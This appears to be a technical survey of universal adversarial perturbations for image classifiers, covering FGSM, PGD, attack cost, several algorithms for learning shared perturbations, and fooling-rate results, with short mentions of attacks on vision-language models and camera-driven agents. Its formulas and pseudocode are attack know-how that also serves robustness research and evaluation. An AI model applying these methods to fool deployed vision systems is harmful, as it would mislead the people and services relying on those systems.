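# Universal adversarial perturbations as starting points for fast attacks on individual images

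## Adversarial perturbations, their budget and their cost

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the change is a faint pattern that an attacker adds to the pixels. People usually don't notice it, but it can completely change the network's answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early example in which a network labels a photograph of a dog as an ostrich.

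Attackers usually compute a new perturbation for each image, called an image-specific perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation can change a network's answer on most natural images. An algorithm computes this universal perturbation once from a set of sample images, and the attacker then only has to add it to each new image. Universal perturbations are generally weaker than image-specific ones, so researchers have tried learning a universal perturbation in advance and adapting it to each image in one or a few steps. Whether this is worth doing depends on how strong the adapted attack is and how much computation it saves, so both need precise definitions.

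### From the loss gradient to a perturbation

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which measures how steeply the loss rises as each pixel value increases. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient.

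The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the model's loss, within a limit. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, written ε (epsilon), lets each value change by at most 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. All the values may change by the full 8 levels at once, because the budget limits only the largest single change. That largest change is called the maximum norm of the perturbation δ, and the limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

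Budgets vary between research areas. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard values for testing robust models, which are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). For universal perturbations, *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 as a popular choice. Success figures at 10/255 and 4/255 are not directly comparable.

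The simplest attack takes one step that uses up the whole budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. This would be the best possible perturbation if the loss were linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the perturbation to work well.

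They explain why such tiny changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so with m = 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 the shift is about 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its expected effect on the sum is zero. A larger image has more values, so the same budget produces a larger shift.

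FGSM was built for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and makes no attempt at the best perturbation. Real loss surfaces curve, and the gradient at the original image soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε )

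The clip operation sets any entry outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearer limit. Implementations usually clip the finished image as well, to keep every pixel between 0 and 255. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8. A pixel value that starts unchanged and moves up at every step reaches +8 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to +10, and clipping returns it to +8.

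The formula does not specify δ₀, the starting perturbation. The pseudocode in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the two usual options, which are to start at zero (the original image) or to draw each entry uniformly at random between −ε and ε. A learned universal perturbation is a third option. The start matters most when few steps follow it. An entry that starts at −ε and should end at +ε reaches only 0 in one step of size ε, and needs a step of 2ε to reach +ε. With a single adaptation step, the step size therefore partly determines how much of the universal perturbation remains in the final one.

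The starting point seems to matter less when an attack takes many steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were similar, and the loss stopped rising after a small number of steps. If that holds generally, a well-chosen starting point adds little to a long attack and is mainly useful for making a short one nearly as good.

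### What the attacker can read

All of this assumes an attacker who can compute the model's gradients, which requires full access to its weights. Akhtar and colleagues call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't access the weights. Some black-box attackers can still send images to the model and see its output, which may be a confidence score for each class or, in the harder case, only the predicted label. They have to search for a good direction by trial and error, often over many queries.

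Other attackers never query the target. In a transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on a substitute model whose gradients they can read, and rely on it to work on the target too. Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker attacks become when transferred. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and its accuracy under a budget of 8/255 was as follows.

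| Source of the gradients | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| An independently trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | – |
| The same network after ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% | – |

In the top row, twenty steps lower accuracy about ten points more than one step does, and seven steps achieve most of that extra drop. A learned start is meant to narrow this gap between one step and many. In the bottom row, perturbations from an ordinarily trained network barely affected the robust one when transferred to it, and extra steps did not help.

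### Three measures of success

Accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker perturbs them. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the perturbation, whether or not the original prediction was right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this measure when they introduced universal perturbations, and the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines it the same way. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attack's stated goal. That goal varies by paper and may be any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong label.

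Different measures of success can give different results for the same attack. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly, and a perturbation gives five of those eight a wrong label but leaves the labels of the two misclassified images unchanged. Accuracy under attack is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Counting success only over the images that were classified correctly before the attack gives 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. If the perturbation also changes one of the two misclassified images to another wrong label, the fooling rate rises to 60% but accuracy under attack stays at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of perturbed images with an incorrect prediction, which gives 70% in both cases.

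The gap widens as the model's accuracy on unaltered images falls, and robust models are often less accurate on them. Among the robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026), this accuracy ranges from 50% to 84%. The least accurate model already misclassifies half the test images, and these can raise the fooling rate without affecting accuracy under attack.

A practical advantage of the fooling rate is that it needs no correct labels. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested models on a million unlabelled web images by measuring how often the prediction stayed the same under attack. This measure, which they call relative robustness, is one minus the fooling rate. For five leading ImageNet models, it fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on the web images. Some of that drop may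 come from the different kind of picture, since the models had trained on ImageNet.

Each of these numbers depends on the attack used. On one CIFAR-10 defence in the same study, 100 steps of plain PGD left 74.96% accuracy, while AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, reduced it to 68.06%. An attack that uses a learned start and beats plain PGD by a few percentage points may therefore still be far from the worst case.

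### Counting the cost

The natural unit of work is the gradient evaluation, one forward and one backward pass for one image. Scionis and colleagues count the two passes separately, so one of their "queries" is half a gradient evaluation. Running PGD afresh on every image costs

N × T

gradient evaluations for N images and T steps. A learned start costs an offline amount C, paid once, and then k adaptation steps per image:

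C + N × k

The learned start takes fewer gradient evaluations than PGD whenever C < N × (T − k). For N = 10,000 images, T = 10 and k = 1, PGD needs 100,000 gradient evaluations and the learned start needs C + 10,000, so learning reduces the total only if C is below 90,000. Ninety passes over a thousand sample images, with one gradient evaluation per image in each pass, would take exactly 90,000.

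The calculation is fair only if both attacks are equally strong, and comparisons most easily go wrong on this point. T should be the number of PGD steps that does the same damage as the adapted start. If the start plus one step only matches three-step PGD, then T is 3 and the upper limit on C drops to 20,000. A universal perturbation with no adaptation is the case k = 0. It needs the least computation per image, but equal strength is hardest to establish for it. For attackers without gradients, the same formula works with model queries as the unit.

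Xie and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on 10,000 images in 766 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, which is less than a millisecond per gradient evaluation. At that speed, the 90,000 evaluations in the example take a little over a minute, so there is little reason to learn a start just to speed up a ten-step attack on a small test set. Saving a significant amount of time requires more images, longer attacks, slower hardware or an attack that is run repeatedly.

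### Who needs fast attacks

The number of passes matters to people who test robustness at scale. AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 passes on a single image by Scionis and colleagues' count, compared with 20 for ten-step PGD. Xie and colleagues' AutoAttack run on the same 10,000 images took 22,328 seconds. At that rate, a million images would take about 26 days per model. Xie and colleagues skipped AutoAttack on their full data set because they estimated that it would take several months.

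Researchers who train robust models need fast attacks throughout training. Adversarial training, the most common defence, repeatedly generates perturbed images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Wong and colleagues point out that with T attack steps this is typically T times slower than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with the same engineering speed-ups applied to both methods, they found that training against seven-step PGD took 68.8 minutes and reached 50.69% accuracy under a strong attack, while training against a one-step attack from a random start took 12.17 minutes and reached 46.06%. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes the overhead of multi-step training as scaling poorly to large data sets and networks. For fine-tuning already robust networks, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found one-step training about four times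 faster than PGD, with slightly lower robustness. A learned start is harder to use in adversarial training because the weights change after every batch. A pattern that suits the network early on may suit it badly later, so the offline computation C can be needed more than once.

Some people add perturbations to their own pictures for protection. *PrivMark* (2026) adds one reusable pattern to photographs so that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, reveal less about the traits of the people in them. Artists worry that someone will fine-tune an image generator to copy their style. The usual protection runs PGD on each picture against the generator's components. According to *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), protecting one 512-pixel image this way takes 7 to 200 seconds on a high-end A100 graphics card and 5 to 120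 minutes on an ordinary processor, which makes it impractical for most people who post pictures online.

A universal perturbation removes that wait but protects less well. The same paper measured protection as the distance between the copycat model's output and the real images, where a larger distance means better protection. Per-image PGD scored 227.6 and a universal perturbation 207.6, at almost the same visibility. To address this, the paper proposes FastProtect, which learns a small bank of patterns in advance and picks one to suit each picture, with no gradient steps at protection time. It runs 200 to 3,500 times faster than the per-image methods, with comparable protection.

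## Learning one perturbation from a set of images

A universal perturbation has to satisfy two conditions. It must stay within the budget, and it must change the network's answer on a required share of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote this as

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  and  P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ r

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives image x, r is the fooling rate the attacker requires, and the probability is taken over all natural images. The algorithm can't use all natural images, so it works on a sample X and checks the second condition there. The paper also reports results with a limit on the Euclidean length of δ instead of its largest entry.

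### One image at a time

The perturbation δ starts at zero. The algorithm adds it to an image from X and checks whether the network's label differs from the one on the clean image. If it does, the algorithm leaves δ unchanged and moves to the next image. Otherwise it uses DeepFool, an earlier attack by three of the same researchers, to approximate the smallest extra perturbation that moves the perturbed image across the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. The algorithm then adds the extra perturbation to δ and clips the result to stay within the budget before taking the next image.

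An update that fools one image can return another to its original label, and clipping can undo part of either image's update. The algorithm therefore makes several passes over X and stops when the fooling rate on X reaches r.

The perturbation this procedure finds depends on the order of the images, and the procedure isn't designed to find the smallest or strongest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X five ways and got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The patterns look alike, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. One network therefore has many universal perturbations that an attacker could use as a starting point.

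For the main experiment they computed δ from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, with a budget of 10/255. They then added it to the 50,000 validation images, which had played no part in the computation. The fooling rates were:

| Network | 10,000 seen images | 50,000 unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
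| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of Euclidean length 2,000 changed the label of 85% of the images, while a random vector of the same length changed about 10%. Directions that fool one image evidently tend to fool others. On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation changed the labels of images in most classes mainly to one of a few "dominant" labels, which nobody had specified in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

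The perturbations partly carry over to other networks. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on more than 53% of images, while the one computed on GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on 39% to 46%. After the researchers trained VGG-F on perturbed images, a new perturbation computed against it still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

### Pushes that cancel

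Each DeepFool push is as short as possible for its own image and takes no account of where δ already points. Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, argued that this wastes much of the work. The length of the sum of two pushes a and b depends on the angle θ between them:

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

Fast-UAP keeps the rest of the algorithm but chooses, among the pushes that fool the current image, the one whose direction is closest to that of the existing δ. Pushes in similar directions add up to a longer one. Two pushes of length 1 have a sum of length 1.73 if the angle between them is 60°, but only of length 1 if it is 120°.

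To reach 60% fooling on the network DenseNet-121, the original algorithm took about 5,100 seconds and Fast-UAP about 1,500. To reach the same rate on ResNet-50, the original needed about 6,500 training images and Fast-UAP 2,500. When both ran until they stopped improving, Fast-UAP's fooling rate was also 6.6 percentage points higher on average over seven networks. Dai and Shu did not settle why aligned pushes lead to a higher final fooling rate as well as faster progress.

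### From separate pushes to an average loss

Fast-UAP still solves a small optimisation problem for every image that resists. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, dropped that inner search. They also pointed out that nothing guarantees the original outer loop will ever finish. Their replacement treats δ the way ordinary training treats the weights of a network, as a set of numbers to adjust by gradient steps on an average loss:

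maximise (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the N images in X. In pseudocode, with a cap β on the loss that the next paragraphs explain:

```
δ ← 0
for each pass over X:
    for each mini-batch B of X:
        g ← average over B of the gradient of min( L(x + δ, y), β )
        δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε )
return δ
```

This is PGD, except that the gradient is averaged over a batch and δ carries over from one batch to the next instead of restarting for each image. Using only the sign of the gradient makes the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared update rules on a network with 95.2% accuracy. Plain gradient steps lowered its accuracy to 42.56%, and sign steps lowered it to 13.79%. Adam and momentum, two standard ways of smoothing or rescaling gradient steps, did about as well as sign steps.

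*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that act from camera images, uses the same loop as a baseline called UAP-RL. This baseline learns δ from a store of recorded frames and then adds it unchanged to every frame the agent sees.

#### Why a few images can dominate

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss grows without bound as p approaches zero, so a perturbation can greatly raise the average loss over the images by pushing p close to zero on a few of them.

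Maximising the average loss over a batch can favour a perturbation that fools few images over one that fools many. For example, in a batch of 100 images, one perturbation might fool five by raising their loss to 60 and leave the other 95 at 0.1, for an average of 3.1. Another might fool 80 by raising their loss to 3, where the correct class has a probability of 5%, and leave the other 20 at 0.1, for an average of 2.4.

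The gradient has the same bias toward images that the network already misclassifies and that need no further change. The derivative of −log p with respect to the network's score for the correct class is p − 1, so an image classified correctly with p = 0.99 contributes a factor of magnitude 0.01, while one that the network already gets badly wrong contributes a factor of magnitude close to 1.

Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped the loss of each image at β. The loss is flat above the cap, so an image that exceeds it contributes no gradient. With β = 9, the two averages in the example become 0.5 and 2.4, so the second perturbation scores higher. The original algorithm was stricter and skipped every image whose label had already changed. With a cap of 9, an image stops contributing only when the probability of the correct class falls below about 0.012%, long after the label has changed.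 This cap still gave a stronger perturbation than no cap on the ImageNet network Inception-V3, in runs over five random subsets of the training data.

#### Strength and time against the original

Both methods ran on the same 5,000 ImageNet images for ten passes with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Shafahi and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on unseen images rather than the fooling rate, which also rises when a perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

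| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the original algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the mini-batch method | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, original algorithm | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, mini-batch method | 482 s | 953 s |

The original algorithm might have improved with more passes, but it had already taken six to twenty times as long. In the formula above, ten passes over 5,000 images make C = 50,000 gradient evaluations. If one adaptation step could then match ten-step PGD, the learned start would reduce the total number of gradient evaluations when attacking more than about 5,600 images.

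### Batch size

The mini-batch method leaves the attacker to choose a batch size, and both extremes cause trouble. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrated the trouble with small batches using two successive gradients. Only four pixel values matter here:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
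|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from one batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient from the next batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

One batch has a large gradient for raising value 4, and the next has a tiny gradient for lowering it. The sign function discards the sizes, so the two steps cancel. The same happens to value 1, so the pixels with the largest gradients in the example end up unchanged. Small batches make this worse because their gradients disagree more often and a pass over the data contains more sign steps.

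A large batch averages out the disagreement between the images' gradients before the sign function is applied. The argument against large batches comes from research on training networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data, and gave evidence that such training tends to end in sharp minima. A minimum is sharp if small changes in the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they raise it slowly. The loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the loss on the training data, and a small shift between the two can raise the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise helps move the weights out of sharp minima.

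The same reasoning applies to a universal perturbation, except that the attacker maximizes the loss. If δ sits on a narrow peak of the average loss for the seen images, the peak for other images lies slightly elsewhere and δ misses it.

Even for ordinary training, researchers dispute why models trained with large batches generalize worse. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) describes the earlier observation that this gap seemed to persist even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites experiments that suggest a simpler cause, which is that large batches mean fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data. The gap disappears once the number of updates is adjusted. With a suitable learning rate, those experiments lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images.

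The same doubt applies to universal perturbations, because Liu and colleagues also changed the number of updates when they varied the batch size. Larger batches made successive gradients agree more and raised the fooling rate up to a point, after which very large batches lowered it. They measured gradient agreement, the number of sign steps and the fooling rate, but not sharpness, so sharpness remains an analogy here. Twenty passes over 10,000 images in batches of 250 make 800 updates, each of which changes an entry by one level. An entry needs 20 updates to go from −10 to +10, so 800 is ample. With all 10,000 images in one batch, twenty passes would make only 20 updates, barely enough for one crossing, so a lack of updates could easily explain a weak result.

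### Adding up gradients before taking the sign

Gradient aggregation keeps the noise of small batches but applies the sign to δ only once per large batch. For each large batch of 250 images it does the following:

```
δ′ ← δ,  G ← 0
repeat M times:
    draw a small batch from the large one
    g ← average gradient of the capped loss at δ′
    δ′ ← clip( δ′ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε )
    G ← G + g
δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(G), −ε, ε )
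```

The algorithm moves a trial copy δ′ in small, noisy steps near δ and adds up the gradients along the way, including their magnitudes, in G. It then discards δ′ and keeps G. In the four-pixel example, G would be positive for all four values, so all four would increase.

For VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the small batches held ten images and M was 100, so each large batch required 1,000 gradient evaluations instead of 250. Over twenty passes, that is 800,000 evaluations, against 200,000 for the ordinary mini-batch method. To check whether the extra gradients alone explain the improvement, Liu and colleagues ran the same inner loop but kept δ′ as the new perturbation. This variant uses just as many gradients but takes the sign at each small step. It did markedly worse, which supports their account of cancelling signs.

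Because of this extra computation, an attacker must use a learned starting point on more images before it saves computation overall. If one adaptation step matches ten-step PGD, as assumed before, it would take attacks on about 89,000 images to offset 800,000 gradient evaluations.

### How far the fooling rates have come

Liu and colleagues reran the older methods on five ImageNet networks with the same budget of 10/255, so theirs is the cleanest comparison. The table shows each method's fooling rates on unseen images, in per cent, for perturbations learned from 10,000 images and from 500. CaffeNet is based on AlexNet.

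| Network | Original, 10,000 | Mini-batch, 10,000 | Aggregation, 10,000 | Original, 500 | Mini-batch, 500 | Aggregation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.5 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 57.3 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 74.5 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 16.6 | 41.7 | 68.3 |
| VGG-16 | 76.7 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 25.3 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 97.4 | 25.0 | 75.7 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 19.1 | 23.4 | 52.1 |
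| Average | 79.0 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 28.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |

With 10,000 images, switching to mini-batch optimisation produced most of the gain. Aggregation added two and a half points on average but nothing on GoogLeNet. Adding momentum to aggregation raised the average fooling rate to 95.93%, about one point above the best earlier method (94.88%), which leaves little room for improvement on this test. But the networks are old and were not trained against attacks, so a fooling rate of 96% at 10/255 is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a robust network at 4/255.

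The gap between the methods is much larger with 500 images. Aggregation raised the mini-batch method's rate on ResNet-152 from 23.4% to 52.1%. The better optimiser therefore helps most when an attacker has few images, and rather little when there are ten per class.

Perturbations originally fooled other networks less often than the network used for learning, but their transfer has improved more. In tests by Liu and colleagues, perturbations from the original algorithm fooled the other four networks on about 42% of images on average, and aggregation with momentum raised this to about 64%. On the network used for learning, the rate rose from 79% to 96%. Transfer is still low between some pairs of networks. The aggregated perturbation from AlexNet, for example, fooled ResNet-152 on only 35.8% of images. Reported transfer rates also vary widely between laboratories. For the original algorithm,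 computed on GoogLeNet and tested on VGG-16, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 39.2%, Dai and Shu 20.7%, and Liu and colleagues 52.9%. All three used 10,000 images and the same budget, so differences in the trained copies of the networks or in image preparation probably explain the disagreement. Gains of five or ten points in transfer are therefore meaningful mainly when both methods were tested in the same paper.

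### Seen and unseen images

The first sign that a perturbation is not universal is that it fools the network more often on the images used to compute it than on other images. In the original experiment with 10,000 images, the largest gap in fooling rate was 1.9 percentage points, on GoogLeNet. With few images, the optimiser can fit features peculiar to those images, just as a network can memorise a small training set.

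Success rates on seen and unseen images can differ widely. *Semantic Router* (2025), an attack on vision-language models, learned a single perturbation from ten images, and it succeeded almost every time on those ten. In one setting with the model LLaVA, the attack's success rate on unseen images was 10%, and it rose to 95% when the perturbation was learned from 50 images. Testing only on the seen images would not have revealed the gap.

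The number of images needed depends on the method and the network. With the original algorithm on GoogLeNet, 500 images, fewer than one per class, gave a fooling rate above 30% on unseen images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that around 2,000 images are enough for 50%. These figures may overstate the method's performance, since the rerun by Liu and colleagues reached only 16.6% on GoogLeNet with 500 images. Shafahi and colleagues found that the mini-batch attack on Inception-V3 improved sharply once the number of images exceeded the number of classes, 1,000. They made 100 passes over the smallest set and ten over the large ones, so a lack of steps does not explain the small sets' weaker results. The fooling rate of the aggregation method levelled off as the set grew.

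Some methods use no training images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) is part of a line of work that tests such perturbations on the same five networks. Earlier data-free perturbations maximise the activity of a network's layers instead of a loss on images. Shafahi and colleagues described them as slightly weaker than perturbations learned from data.

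Accuracy after the attack can also hide the gap between training and unseen images, because the network starts out more accurate on the images it was trained on. On VGG-16, the mini-batch perturbation left accuracy at 23.1% on training images and 22.5% on unseen ones, but accuracy before the attack was 81.4% and 70.9%. The perturbation was therefore slightly more effective on training images, removing 72% of the accuracy there and 68% on unseen images. On Inception-V1, the same calculation gives 78% and 72%.

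#### Varying the network as well

Dynamic maximin optimisation, from 2025, changes the problem the optimiser solves, whereas gradient aggregation changes how it uses the images. Between updates of δ, inner steps adjust the network's weights and the images to lower the loss, and δ then has to raise the loss on this harder pair. This is a max-min-min problem, with maximisation over δ and minimisation over weights and over images. A curriculum spreads the search across the combined space of weights and images. A perturbation that works across many nearby networks and images should depend less on the peculiarities of one network and one sample. With 500 ImageNet images, the method raised the average fooling rate by about 12% over the best earlier approach and transferred better between networks.

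A perturbation can work on unseen types of user prompt as well as unseen images and networks. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) attacks SAM3, a model that outlines an object through a video after a user marks it with a mask, a point or a box. A perturbation learned only with masks lowered the model's score for point prompts to 7.1 out of 100 on one standard set of videos.

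#### A formal gap, and a problem with clipping

In 2026 Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, formally defined the gap as the expected difference between the average loss on the seen images and the average loss over the whole population of images. They proved that the gap is limited by the algorithm's stability, measured by how far the resulting perturbation moves when a single image in X is replaced and the algorithm is rerun. If the attacker learns δ on a substitute network, the gap can grow by a further amount that is at most proportional to the distance between the substitute's weights and the target's.

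Jin and colleagues' second result applies to programs that keep perturbed images within the pixel range by clipping δ itself to fit each image and carrying the clipped version forward. They proved that if such an algorithm converges, it converges to a perturbation that fits every image in X at once. Suppose a pixel is pure black in one image and pure white in another. With a budget of 10, the black image allows δ to lie between 0 and 10 at that pixel, and the white image allows −10 to 0, so δ must be zero there. With many images, this restriction can leave almost no room to attack.

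They propose a fixed limit instead, the average of the individual images' limits. If half the images are black at that pixel and half are white, the average limit runs from −5 to 5. Their algorithm combines this limit with ordinary gradient steps and random noise. They prove a bound on its stability that shrinks quickly at first and later grows towards a constant.

The clipping result probably matters less for the methods above than it first appears. The published mini-batch and aggregation algorithms clip δ only to the budget, and an implementation can clip the finished image without changing δ. The result also assumes convergence, which may not hold because sign steps of constant size tend to keep moving δ back and forth. A small gap between success on seen and unseen images is also weak evidence that a perturbation is strong, since a perturbation of zero has no gap but fails equally on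 both.

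## What a shared perturbation loses and what one step recovers

Even a universal perturbation that works as well on unseen images as on seen ones is a compromise, because the images' gradients point in different directions. The resulting loss of strength is easy to calculate in a linear model, where the gradient doesn't depend on the pixel values. For example, suppose two images have four pixel values each, the perturbation budget is 1, and the gradient of the loss is (3, 2, −1, 1) for image A and (3, −1, 2, 1) for image B. A perturbation changes each image's loss by its dot product with that image's gradient.

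The best perturbation for A takes the signs of A's gradient, (1, 1, −1, 1), and raises A's loss by 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. B's best perturbation also raises B's loss by 7. Each works badly on the other image. For example, A's perturbation raises B's loss by only 3 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 1. The best shared perturbation takes the signs of the average gradient, (3, 0.5, 0.5, 1). This gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises the loss by 5 on each image.

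The shared pattern is weaker than each image's own pattern only at entries where the two gradients have opposite signs. At the second pixel value, the shared pattern moves up, which raises A's loss but lowers B's by 1, whereas B's own pattern would have raised it by 1. The same happens to A at the third value. Each image's loss therefore rises by 5 instead of a possible 7.

### The direction that many images share

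For real networks, the question is how much the images' own perturbations have in common. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, built a universal perturbation directly from that common part:

```
for each of n images xᵢ:
    aᵢ ← image-specific perturbation of xᵢ
    uᵢ ← aᵢ / ‖aᵢ‖₂
M ← matrix whose rows are u₁, …, uₙ
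return the top right singular vector of M
```

Dividing by the Euclidean length ‖aᵢ‖₂ leaves only the direction of each perturbation. The top right singular vector is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of its squared inner products with the rows, so it is the direction best aligned with all the image-specific perturbations. The attacker then scales v to the desired length. The image-specific perturbations can come from the plain gradient, FGSM or DeepFool. The attacker needs no hidden layers, training data or optimisation loop.

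With the gradients of A and B as the rows, v points along their sum, (6, 1, 1, 2), whose signs again give the shared pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared cosine between v and each gradient is 0.7. Kamath and colleagues use λ for the average of this squared cosine over all images, which equals the top eigenvalue of the average of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ. This average would be 1 if all the perturbations lay on one line, and close to 0 if they pointed in random directions in a space of many pixels.

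They prove that a large λ guarantees a good universal perturbation. Suppose the image-specific attack fools a share P of images, and choose a number c between 0 and √λ. A perturbation along v that is 1/c times as long as the longest image-specific one then fools at least

P − (1 − λ) / (1 − c²)

of the images. The proof assumes that any perturbation reaching far enough in the direction of an image's own perturbation also fools the network on that image. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the shared perturbation is twice as long and loses at most 40 percentage points. With λ = 0.3 it could lose 93 points, so the guarantee is nearly empty.

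The guarantee also ignores the perturbation's sign, because squaring discards it. The proof counts an image as fooled if either v or −v fools it, but an attacker must use the same one for all images. In a two-class linear model, every perturbation lies on the same line, so λ is 1, yet the images of one class need +v and those of the other need −v. A single vector therefore fools only about half of the images if the classes are balanced. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which applies the same construction to neural networks that decode transmitted messages, adds a step that optimises the signed length along the chosen direction.

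#### What 64 images gave

Kamath and colleagues computed v from 64 ImageNet validation images and measured fooling rates on the validation set. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, which the table gives as a share of the average image's length. The last column shows results for the original 2017 algorithm, run on the same 64 images.

| Network | Length | From gradients | From FGSM | From DeepFool | Original algorithm |
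|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| VGG-19 | 4% | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| VGG-16 | 14.2% | 34% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | 14.2% | 38% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.2% | 28% | 24% | 29% | 28% |

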